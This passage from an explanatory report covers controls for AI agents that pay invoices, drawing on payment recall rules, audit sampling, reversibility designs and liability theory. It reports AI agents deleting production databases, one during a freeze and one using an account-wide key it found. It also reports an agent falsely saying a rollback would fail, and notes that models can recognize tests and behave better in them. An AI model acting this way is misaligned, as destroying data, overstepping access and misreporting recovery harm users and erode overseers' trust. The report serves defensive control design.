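Ordinary euro transfers follow the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024). The sender's bank has ten banking days to recall a duplicate payment or one caused by a technical problem, and 13 months to recall a fraudulent one. It can recall each payment only once. The recipient's bank then has 15 banking days to answer, and may need the recipient's permission to take the money, depending on national law and its contract with the recipient. The recall fails if the account is closed or has too little in it, or if the recipient refuses or doesn't reply.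 For other mistakes, such as the missing cartons, the sender's bank can pass on a request but must warn its customer that the money may not come back.

Instant payments are harder to recover because the recipient can spend the money at once. SEPA Instant moves euros between accounts in under ten seconds at any hour, and EU law now makes it mandatory for most euro-area banks, according to Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026). FedNow is the US Federal Reserve's equivalent. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sender's bank should request a return within 60 days of settlement, though it can report fraud later. The recipient's bank may return all, part or none of the money. A thief can move the money elsewhere within minutes, so even a request made well within the 60 days may come too late.

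Cards give a buyer more protection, because a dispute can cover goods that never arrived. Visa cardholders have up to 120 days from the transaction or expected delivery to file a dispute, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. When a bankrupt seller fails to deliver, Visa has counted the 120 days from the last expected delivery date, up to 540 days after the transaction. A company should still read its card agreement, because the issuer's own rules decide billing errors on business cards, according to BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019).

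Our company could set the agent's permissions to reflect these differences. The agent could pay new suppliers by card and established ones by ordinary transfer, with no access to instant payments. With an established supplier, the company may not need the banks to recover the $500, because it can deduct that amount from the next carton invoice if the supplier agrees that the cartons were missing.

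Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders was much harder to recover. The bank noticed the error the next day and asked for its money back, but the legal dispute that followed lasted two years. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, which Revlon owed them but did not have to repay until 2023. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it settles a real debt and the creditor had no notice of the mistake. A trial court ruled for the lenders on that basis in February 2021, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, partly because the debt was not yet due.

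### The cost of slow detection

A company can estimate how much an undetected fault could cost it with a simple formula:

*exposure = loss per day × days until detection × share not recovered*

Suppose our agent sends out its full daily cap of $1.5 million in bad payments each working day, and the company eventually recovers 80% of the money. If someone notices after one day, the company loses 20% of $1.5 million, or $0.3 million. If nobody notices for 20 working days, about the time between monthly reconciliations, it loses $6 million.

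The second figure is probably too low, because the share that a company can recover falls over time. If it recovers 80% of payments from the last five days, while US reversals are still possible, but only 20% of older ones, the loss after 20 days would be $1.5 million on the recent payments and $18 million on the rest, or $19.5 million in total. Faster detection therefore reduces the number of bad payments and raises the share that the company recovers.

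Ordinary errors cost far less. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong might waste about $10,000 a day. Over 20 days, with 80% recovered, the company would lose $40,000. It might accept that loss, but it also needs to plan for the larger figure, because the cap allows a loss of that size.

The three factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the exposure. A company that can't speed up its reconciliation could lower the daily cap or use more reversible payment methods. If it could recover nothing, for example because the agent was sending instant payments to thieves, only the cap and the speed of detection would limit its losses.

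This formula suits losses that build up day by day. An agent with permission to delete data can do all its damage in seconds, and the loss then depends mostly on whether a copy survives.

### Cases in which agents deleted data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), and the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

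The false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, if Lemkin had believed it and given up on recovering the data. A company should check the backup system directly to see what it can recover, rather than rely on what the agent reports.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, had a narrower escape in February 2026. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what already exists. That file was on an old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. While cleaning up the duplicates, Claude Code loaded the old file, which included the live course platform, and ran a command that destroyed everything the file listed.

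The command erased two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, along with all the automatic backups Grigorev could see. Alexey On Data's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Amazon's support staff found another copy on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Claude had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

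In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the explanation from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access key on the user's computer that worked for the entire Railway account, and used it to delete the database through Railway's API. A person deleting it on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately.

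The deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the founder, believing the backups had gone too, began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, recovered all the data.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, published in October 2026, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of the Swedish television production *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, so the agent's part in the loss is disputed.

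People usually hear about such cases because someone chose to publish them, so they can't show how often agents delete data or how often it is recovered. Grigorev and PocketOS both recovered their data because a provider could restore it. The customer could not see the copy that Amazon found, so neither the customer nor an agent using the customer's login could delete it.

### Designs that make actions reversible

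Companies can often arrange an agent's work so that mistakes are easy to undo. One way is staging, in which the agent prepares a change that takes effect only later. Railway lets users collect changes to a project, review the differences and discard any they don't want before anything goes live. Our agent does something similar when it schedules Friday's payment on Monday. Until Friday, an employee can correct a mistake by deleting one line from the queue. The delay does no harm as long as the invoice isn't due before then.

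Soft deletion does the same for data. The software hides a deleted file but keeps it for a set period in case someone wants it back. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began applying its 48-hour period to deletions made through the API as well. Forty-eight hours may be too short for many companies, since a file deleted on Friday evening would be gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returned to work. The period should be longer than the company normally takes to notice a problem. If only a monthly reconciliation would reveal that delivery records were missing, our company should keep deleted records for at least two months.

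Versioned records keep every earlier state of a file, so an agent that overwrites a supplier's address doesn't destroy the old one. This helps only if the agent can't delete the old versions.

Backups need the same protection. Grigorev's visible backups belonged to the database that Terraform was managing, so they disappeared with it. Grigorev now keeps additional copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. A test like this might have shown the Swedish production that its backup system had failed.

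When nobody can restore the earlier state, a company can use a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an old one. The saga pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987, divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating transaction. If the job fails partway through, the software runs the compensating transactions in reverse order.

Suppose the agent enters an invoice in the ledger, schedules the payment and emails the supplier to say when the money will arrive. If the invoice turns out to be false, the software sends a second email to correct the first, cancels the payment and reverses the ledger entry. This corrects the ledger and the payment queue, but the supplier has read the first email and may have acted on it.

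*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes deciding in advance which actions a company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for those it can't compensate for at all. This is a better basis for approvals than the payment amount alone. Our company could let the agent schedule a $5,000 payment to a regular supplier by itself, but have a person approve a $500 instant payment to a new supplier or any export of the supplier list.

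### Research on undo for AI agents

Little research exists on undo for agents, though it is growing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and governance, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes mechanisms for restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as a completed payment, are rarer still.

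Most progress has been in environments that the developer controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's context together with the state of its environment. If the agent goes wrong, the system restores both to an earlier point but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent needn't repeat the same mistake. This works for programming, where software can copy all the files before each step, but not for payments, because a company can't restore its bank's records to an earlier state.

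*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems that adapt the saga pattern. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work, so recovery depends on whether the model planned them correctly. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and a severity score determines whether the system keeps or reverses each group of actions.

Rolling back an agent can cause errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier state can make an agent repeat actions that other people have already seen, unless the system records which actions have already been taken. Suppose our agent pays the carton supplier $2,000, then crashes, and the company restores it to its state just before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays again.

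The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the payment software accept each reference only once, so that a repeated request has no effect. Another system in the same study, Planarian, restores the agent's local files from a copy and runs compensating actions for changes it made elsewhere. It works only if those actions exist and succeed, and for an instant payment the compensating action is a request for the money back, which the recipient may refuse.

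### Where reversibility runs out

Delays reduce the benefit of using an agent. If a supplier ships only after receiving payment, a four-day hold on the payment delays the goods by four days. Some actions are also more dangerous to delay than to get wrong. If a thief is using a stolen login, the company should cancel it at once and apologize later if the alarm was false. A delay also stops a bad payment only if somebody reviews the queue before the payment goes out.

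An action can also look reversible when it isn't. A developer who had used Railway's website could reasonably have assumed that deletions through the API had the same 48-hour grace period. A company that overpays a supplier by $20,000 can normally expect a refund, but not if the supplier goes bankrupt that week. The best way to find out whether an action can be reversed is to try reversing it, by restoring a file or recalling a small test payment, before the company needs to.

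Undoing an error becomes harder as other work builds on it. If our company discovered that its ledger had been corrupted ten working days earlier and restored the last good copy, it would lose nearly 5,000 correctly entered invoices. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may also require changing what the others did in response.

Finally, small reversible steps can add up to a permanent change. Suppose our agent tidies the archive by deleting 1% of the old delivery records each day, and the software keeps deleted records for 30 days. Anyone could reverse a deletion within that time, but after 130 days all the records would be gone for good. A nightly comparison with the previous day's copy would show only a small change each time, so the company should also compare its records with a copy from several months ago.

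## Reasonable assurance, materiality and tolerable error

Internal control provides only reasonable assurance, not certainty, that a company will meet its objectives. A company that had three people check every invoice and counted its stock every night would still make mistakes, and the checks would cost more than most of the mistakes they caught.

Suppose wrong invoices cost our company $200,000 a month. A check that costs $30,000 a month and catches 90% of the errors by value saves $180,000. A second, equally good check would catch 90% of the remaining $20,000, so the company would spend $30,000 to save $18,000.

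Some failures, such as collusion and management override, remain possible whatever the company spends. The PCAOB says safeguards can reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

Under US law, reasonable assurance is the degree that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs," as the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) explains. The PCAOB similarly says, in a note to paragraph .48 of AS 2201, that an individual control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation to be ..." A deviation is a case in which the control didn't work as prescribed, such as a $7,000 payment that went out without the manager's approval. An auditor who finds one has to consider what it implies about the other payments, but doesn't have to judge the control ineffective.

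### Deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses

The PCAOB defines a deficiency as a flaw in a control's design or operation that keeps staff from preventing or detecting misstatements in time during their normal work. If an invoice-matching control has a price tolerance of 50%, its design is deficient because it will miss large overcharges even when it works as intended. If the tolerance is 2% but an employee releases flagged invoices without looking at them, the control's operation is deficient.

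Auditors grade deficiencies by severity. The examples below are invented, and a real auditor would need more facts to classify them.

| Grade | Definition | Possible example | Whom the auditor must tell in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Any flaw of the kind described above | A manager skipped one month's review of access rights | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Several employees can change the price tolerance, though a monthly review would reveal a large change | Management and the audit committee |
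| Material weakness | Leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will escape prevention and timely detection | The agent records both deliveries and invoices, and nobody counts the stock | Management and the audit committee |

The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, whether or not one has occurred. An unprotected supplier list can be a material weakness before anyone adds a fake supplier to it. Auditors don't have to express the likelihood as a percentage. Handing all 10,000 invoices to one agent can make an old flaw more serious, because the volume of transactions affects how large a misstatement could be. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness.

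### Materiality and the 5% rule of thumb

A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person relying on the accounts would consider it important. As a shortcut, many companies and auditors have treated errors under 5% as immaterial unless they involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers.

The SEC staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step in judging materiality but say that relying on it alone has no basis in accounting literature or law. In their example, a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4% can't assume the errors are immaterial.

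A small error can matter because of what it conceals. Suppose our company's bank can demand early repayment of a loan if annual profit falls below $12 million. The company reports $12.05 million, but the true figure is $11.95 million. The error is less than 1% of profit, yet it hides a breach of the loan agreement. Other warning signs on the staff's list include errors that turn a loss into a profit, increase managers' bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction.

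Errors also don't cancel out just because they have opposite effects on profit. If a company materially overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading.

When materiality is left to managers' judgment, they can use that judgment to excuse large errors. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined companies' correspondence with the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin.

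Materiality is a standard for the accuracy of accounts, so it doesn't limit how much money a company can waste. If an AI agent bought $500,000 of cartons nobody needed and recorded every purchase correctly, the accounts could still be perfectly accurate.

### The arithmetic of audit sampling

Auditors rarely examine every transaction, so they decide how many deviations they can accept and how many items to test. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls the highest acceptable rate of deviations from a control the tolerable rate. It suggests 5% or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more when the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence.

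If a share *d* of all items deviates and the auditor tests *n* items at random, then

*chance of finding no deviations = (1 − d)^n*

If the true deviation rate is 5%, the chance that a sample of 59 items contains no deviations is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The chance is even smaller if the rate is higher. An auditor who tests 59 items and finds no deviations can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

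Large audit firms use figures like these. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six firms and found that they usually planned for no deviations. Their typical settings implied samples of 22 to 59 items, with 22 corresponding to 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate.

Even a few deviations weaken the conclusion. Two deviations in a sample of 60 is a rate of only 3.3%, but a control with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer about 42% of the time. The PCAOB says an auditor who finds two may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding the tolerable rate is too high.

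Misstatements normally occur at a lower rate than deviations, because a payment without a recorded approval may still be for the right amount to the right supplier. An auditor who sets a 5% tolerable rate is therefore not accepting $1 million of wrong payments a month at our company. The tolerable rate is also unrelated to the 5% rule of thumb for materiality, which applies to profit. If our company earns $12 million a year, 5% of its profit is $600,000, while 5% of its $240 million in supplier payments is $12 million.

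Sampling is good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. The table shows this for our company's 10,000 monthly payments.

| Bad payments in 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | About 300 |
| 10 | 6% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes a bad payment on sight. If the auditor recognized only half of them, the 95% in the first row would fall to 78%. A sample of recorded payments, however large, also can't reveal an invoice that the agent never entered. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk, and it remains even if the auditor examines every recorded payment.

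The size of the population has almost no effect on the sample size an auditor needs. Testing 59 payments supports the same conclusion about 10,000 payments as about 10 million. But a 5% deviation rate means 500 deviations in 10,000 payments and 500,000 in 10 million, so a company that expands its agent's work a thousandfold may want a much lower tolerable rate.

### Error tolerances for probabilistic systems

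Tolerable error is a suitable standard for AI agents because nobody can promise that a language model will never make a mistake. A company can decide what error rate it will accept, check enough of the invoices an agent has processed to estimate its actual rate, and stop the agent if that rate is too high. It can do this without understanding how the model works, just as auditors test clerks' work without knowing how the clerks think.

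COSO's 2026 guidance says the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" because generative AI is probabilistic. COSO expects companies to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, security and how often the model changes, but it does not require this. The change would depart less from current practice than it sounds, since auditors already accept controls that sometimes deviate.

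Using several measures helps only if a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. An agent that reads 99.9% of invoices correctly but occasionally emails suppliers' bank details to strangers shouldn't pass just because its average score is high.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for this reason. The score combines consistency, predictability and robustness to changes such as a reworded request. The paper tests 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The overall score improved only slightly over two years, though the models became considerably more accurate. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe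 violations were rare.

The researchers also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it acts alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Our company might accept a 10% error rate in drafts that an employee corrects, but only a much lower rate in payments that go straight to the bank.

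Accepting a small error rate is sensible when errors are small compared with the whole, roughly independent, not chosen to evade testing, and harmful mainly to the company that accepts them. An AI agent can make errors that violate any of these conditions.

### Rare actions with very large losses

Suppose our agent gets 1% of payments wrong and loses the full $2,000 each time, for an average cost of $20 per payment. Now suppose that one payment in 100,000 also leads the agent to do something disastrous, such as deleting the company's records, at a cost of $20 million. The error rate rises from 1% to 1.001%, which no ordinary sample could detect, but the disaster adds $200 to the average cost per payment, ten times as much as all the common errors together.

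Testing can't easily rule out such an error. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *d* takes about 3/*d* trials without a failure. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 payments, or two and a half years of our company's work, and the model would probably change several times in that period.

Even the average cost of $220 is misleading here, because the company usually loses nothing, sometimes loses $2,000, and about once every ten months faces a loss larger than its annual profit. If it couldn't survive that loss or reverse the action, it would have no later months over which to average the loss.

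As a partial solution, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself exceed the misstatement they can tolerate. Christensen and colleagues found that all six firms required or encouraged this for large items. This works for payments because the amount is visible in advance, but less well for an agent's other actions, since a command that deletes a temporary file can look much like one that deletes the supplier records.

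A severity score doesn't fully solve this either. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, so four minor violations count the same as one severe one. That ratio may be reasonable for incorrect refunds, but it would greatly understate the loss of a whole database. They advise treating any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint.

### One fault repeated across every transaction

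When errors are independent, their total across many transactions is predictable. If each of 10,000 monthly invoices has its own 1% chance of being wrong, our company will have about 100 wrong invoices a month, almost always between 70 and 130, and can budget for them.

Suppose instead that the agent is normally perfect, but each month there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it get every invoice wrong. The long-run average is still 100 wrong invoices a month, but the company would go about eight years on average without an error, then have a month with 10,000 errors and up to $20 million of bad payments. A sample taken at the end of that month would reveal the problem, but only after the money had been paid. Samples from earlier months would have given no warning, because a test of one version of the agent is weak evidence about the next.

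A repeated fault can also be too small to attract attention. If the agent fails to claim a 2% discount for prompt payment, the company loses $40 on an average invoice, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore. Across 10,000 invoices a month, the company loses $400,000. SEC staff tell companies to consider misstatements together as well as separately, and a company should assess its agent's small losses the same way.

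Good evidence indicates that models' errors repeat. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that success over repeated runs often deviates from *p*^*k*, the rate expected if the runs were independent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents attempted each analytical task three times. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded at a task all three times or failed all three times.

Because these errors are consistent, a company that knows which invoices its agent gets wrong can send them to an employee. But running the agent again won't correct the errors, and a low overall error rate can hide a group of invoices that the agent handles badly. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 invoices are in foreign currencies, and the agent gets 30% of them and 0.4% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is still about 1%. A random sample of 60 would contain no foreign-currency invoices about 30% of the time.

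The remedy is to divide the items into similar groups and sample each group separately. The PCAOB already lets auditors group items this way, though mainly to reduce the number they have to test. For an agent, useful groupings would include invoice format, language and currency, and the company should draw a new sample after each change to the model or prompt.

Auditors also rely on independence when they combine several layers of checking. An appendix to AS 2315 gives a formula that some of them use for planning:

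*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × detail risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise without any controls. The other three risks are the chances that the company's controls, the auditor's broad comparisons of figures and the auditor's tests of individual items would each miss it. If the four risks are 100%, 50%, 30% and 33%, the chance that a material misstatement goes undetected is about 5%. Three fairly weak checks are strong together only if they fail for different reasons. If the company and its auditor both used the same AI model to read invoices, a misstatement the model missed could get past all three checks, and the true risk could be close to 30%.

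### Errors chosen to escape the test

Deliberate misstatements, unlike accidental errors, are often designed to escape auditors' notice. The SEC staff wrote their bulletin after the agency's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then dismissed them as immaterial, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. These companies knew from the 5% rule how much they could get away with. The staff responded that even immaterial misstatements can be unlawful if managers make them intentionally.

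A random sample is harder to evade than a fixed threshold because nobody knows in advance which items the auditor will pick. But a thief can still benefit from stealing rarely. Suppose someone gets the agent to pay ten fake invoices of $4,900 each month, just below its $5,000 limit. A monthly sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one. After a year, the company has about a 51% chance of having caught one, and the thief has taken $588,000.

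The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error, and tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make the tests less predictable. It also tells them to consider why a deviation happened. One misread price in a sample of 60 suggests an error rate of around 1.7%, but if the deviation is a fake invoice, that rate is of little use and the auditor has reason to investigate whoever created the invoice.

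A test can miss an agent's errors even when the agent isn't planning a fraud. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of test invoices, the errors that remain will be ones the test can't detect. A model that recognizes tests can also behave better in them than in daily work. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, so a good score on their measures is not evidence that an agent would resist a supplier trying to fool it.

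### Harm to people outside the company

Materiality depends on what matters to investors and others who rely on the accounts. Suppose our agent leaks 1,000 suppliers' bank details, and thieves use them to steal $2 million from the suppliers. If the company spends $50,000 on legal fees and apologizing to the suppliers, the cost is less than half a percent of its profit. An accountant could reasonably call that cost immaterial, even though the leak matters a great deal to the suppliers.

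Outsiders' losses affect a company's accounts if they lead to lawsuits, fines or lost business, and the SEC staff's list of warning signs includes effects on regulatory compliance. But the company's costs may be much smaller than the harm or arrive years later. A company that sets its tolerances by its own losses will therefore accept too much risk to other people.

A supplier whose details leak usually hasn't agreed to the risk, unlike someone who accepts a 1% chance of losing their own money. For actions that could seriously harm outsiders, the tolerance for error should depend on the size of the harm, no matter who bears it, and people outside the company should have a say in setting it.

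### How aviation sets its tolerances

Aviation regulators accept a far lower probability of failure when the failure could kill people. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its consequences.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
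|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among 100 different failures that could each cause a fatal accident.

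An auditor's 5% is a rate per transaction, while aviation's limits are per hour. Our agent handles about 60 invoices per working hour, so a 5% rate would mean about three deviations an hour, or about three billion times the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures. But most deviations would be harmless, and aviation also tolerates fairly frequent minor failures. The more useful difference is that aviation's tolerance falls steeply as the possible harm rises, whereas a single tolerable rate applies equally to a missing signature and a stolen payment.

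Testing alone can't verify a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one airplane. Manufacturers instead combine evidence about individual parts with an analysis of how they could fail together. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgment because data on failure rates are often imprecise. A company has even less data for an AI agent, because it can't look up how often a language model will misunderstand an email the model has never seen.

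Some of the FAA's other rules don't depend on precise probabilities:

- No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.
- Failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.
- If a failure is possible only in certain phases of a flight, the manufacturer can't average its risk over the whole flight.
- Manufacturers should consider harm to people outside the airplane, such as ground crew.

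Our company could apply the same rules to its worst losses. A large theft through the agent might require both a fake entry in the approved supplier list and a change to the daily payment cap. If one administrator's login can change both the list and the cap, a single stolen password defeats both safeguards, so the company should count them as one.

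## Why organizations often detect and correct instead of blocking in advance

Many companies have good reasons to let most transactions go ahead and look for the bad ones afterwards. They can often get a wrong payment back, whereas aviation regulators concentrate on prevention because nobody can undo a plane crash.

### What blocks cost

Blocks delay good transactions along with bad ones. Suppose 50 of our company's 10,000 monthly payments are bad, and a check holds 90% of those but also 2% of the good ones. It would hold 45 bad payments and 199 good ones, so about four in five of the held payments would be good. The enforced checks that Jing tested on computer commands refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, our company would hold about 1,100 good payments a month.

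The people who write rules also can't foresee every exception. If a company's warehouse roof starts leaking on a Sunday, and the only roofer who answers the phone wants $3,000 before starting, software that pays only approved suppliers will block the payment while the stock gets wet. The company could add an exception for emergencies, but then anyone who wanted to avoid the rule could claim an emergency.

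The information needed to judge a payment often arrives after the payment is due, so even a very careful check beforehand can't use it. Our company learns whether the cartons are strong enough when it packs them, and whether it has earned a supplier's volume discount at the end of the year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2024), auditors looking for past overpayments check records for items that never arrived and discounts that nobody applied.

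Finally, discretion is much of what a company pays employees for. It hires a purchasing manager to decide whether a late supplier deserves another chance, and if it could write down the right answer to every such question, it wouldn't need the manager. Our company likewise chose an agent over an office bot because the agent is more flexible, and every block reduces that flexibility.

### Comparing the costs

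Suppose the 50 bad payments average $2,000, so they would cost the company $100,000 a month if nobody looked for them. The gains from the two approaches are

*gain from checking first = losses × share stopped − cost of checking*

*gain from checking afterwards = losses × share found × share recovered − cost of checking*

If employees check every payment before it goes out, at $8 each, the checks cost $80,000. If the checks stop 90% of the bad payments, they save $90,000, for a net gain of $10,000.

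Checking afterwards might cost only $10,000, because employees can use supplier statements, stock counts and complaints to choose which payments to investigate. If they find 90% of $100,000 in bad payments and recover 80% of that money, the company gets back $72,000, for a net gain of $62,000.

Both approaches catch $90,000 of bad payments, but checking first costs $70,000 more, so it is the better choice only if checking afterward would recover less than $20,000 of that money, or about 22%.

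The number of bad payments matters too. With 200 a month instead of 50, checking first would come out slightly ahead, by $280,000 to $278,000, even if the company still recovered 80%. The cost of the checks would stay the same while the unrecovered losses grew.

These figures leave out the cost of delay. If checking first made 199 good payments late, and each late payment cost the company $50 in fees and lost goodwill, the total of $9,950 would wipe out almost all of the $10,000 gain.

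### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

Governments face a similar choice between regulating safety before any harm occurs and making people pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, identifies four factors that determine which is better:

- Liability has the advantage when the people creating a risk know more about it than the authorities do, and regulation when the authorities know more.
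- Regulation is more attractive if the people who cause harm couldn't pay for all of it.
- Regulation is also more attractive if they might escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to them.
- Each system has administrative costs.

Shavell concludes that societies broadly make sensible choices. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

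The factors apply fairly well to our company. Employees often know more about a purchase than whoever wrote the payment rules, which is a reason to check afterwards. There is more reason to check first when recipients can't or won't repay, or when nobody would notice an error.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out the mathematics. A firm spends *x* on care and then has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), causing harm *h*. Society does best if the firm minimizes its spending on care plus the expected harm:

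*x + p(x) × h*

Under liability, the firm minimizes only what it expects to pay. If its assets are *y* and its chance of being sued after an accident is *q*, that is

*x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)*

The firm takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or its assets are smaller than the harm. Neither condition matters under regulation, because the firm must meet a standard whatever it expects to pay. But the regulator can't observe each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard suited to the average. That standard is too strict for safe firms and too lenient for dangerous ones.

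Suppose a firm can reduce the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*) by spending *x* thousand dollars. An accident at one firm would cause $4,000 of harm, and an accident at another would cause $196,000. Both firms could pay for the harm, but victims sue only a quarter of the time.

| Approach | Safer firm spends | More dangerous firm spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
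| Ideal | $1,000 | $13,000 | $30,000 |
| Regulation alone | $9,000 | $9,000 | $38,000 |
| Liability alone | $0 | $6,000 | $38,000 |
| Liability plus a $1,000 standard | $1,000 | $6,000 | $37,000 |

With these numbers, regulation and liability work equally well alone, and combining them works better. Shavell shows that the combination is best whenever liability gives firms somewhat too little incentive to take care. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If liability's incentives are weak enough, adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

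An AI agent with no assets to lose is in that last position. But liability in this model works only by changing behavior. A company that checks its agent's payments afterwards can also recover money and fix weaknesses, so these checks can be worthwhile even if they deter nobody.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) explains why checking only after harm occurs tends to be cheap. Suppose a $2,000 sprinkler system reduces the chance of a restaurant fire from 4% to 1%, a fire causes $100,000 of harm, and finding out whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court investigates only after a fire, so if the threat of a lawsuit has persuaded restaurants to install sprinklers, the expected cost of investigation is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

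The saving also lets a court investigate in more depth. In Shavell's example, inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if an inspection costs less than $1,000, but investigating after a fire is worthwhile at any cost up to $100,000. Similarly, our company could spend a day investigating one disputed invoice, but not a day on each of 10,000 invoices.

This argument depends on people noticing the harm, and on those who could prevent it expecting to pay if they don't. An agent's payments may not meet these conditions. People notice a fire, but a wrong payment may leave no visible sign. And if the restaurants didn't expect to pay for failing to install sprinklers, investigating fires would still cost only $20 per restaurant on average, but the chance of a fire would stay at 4%.

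### The Green Book's preference for prevention

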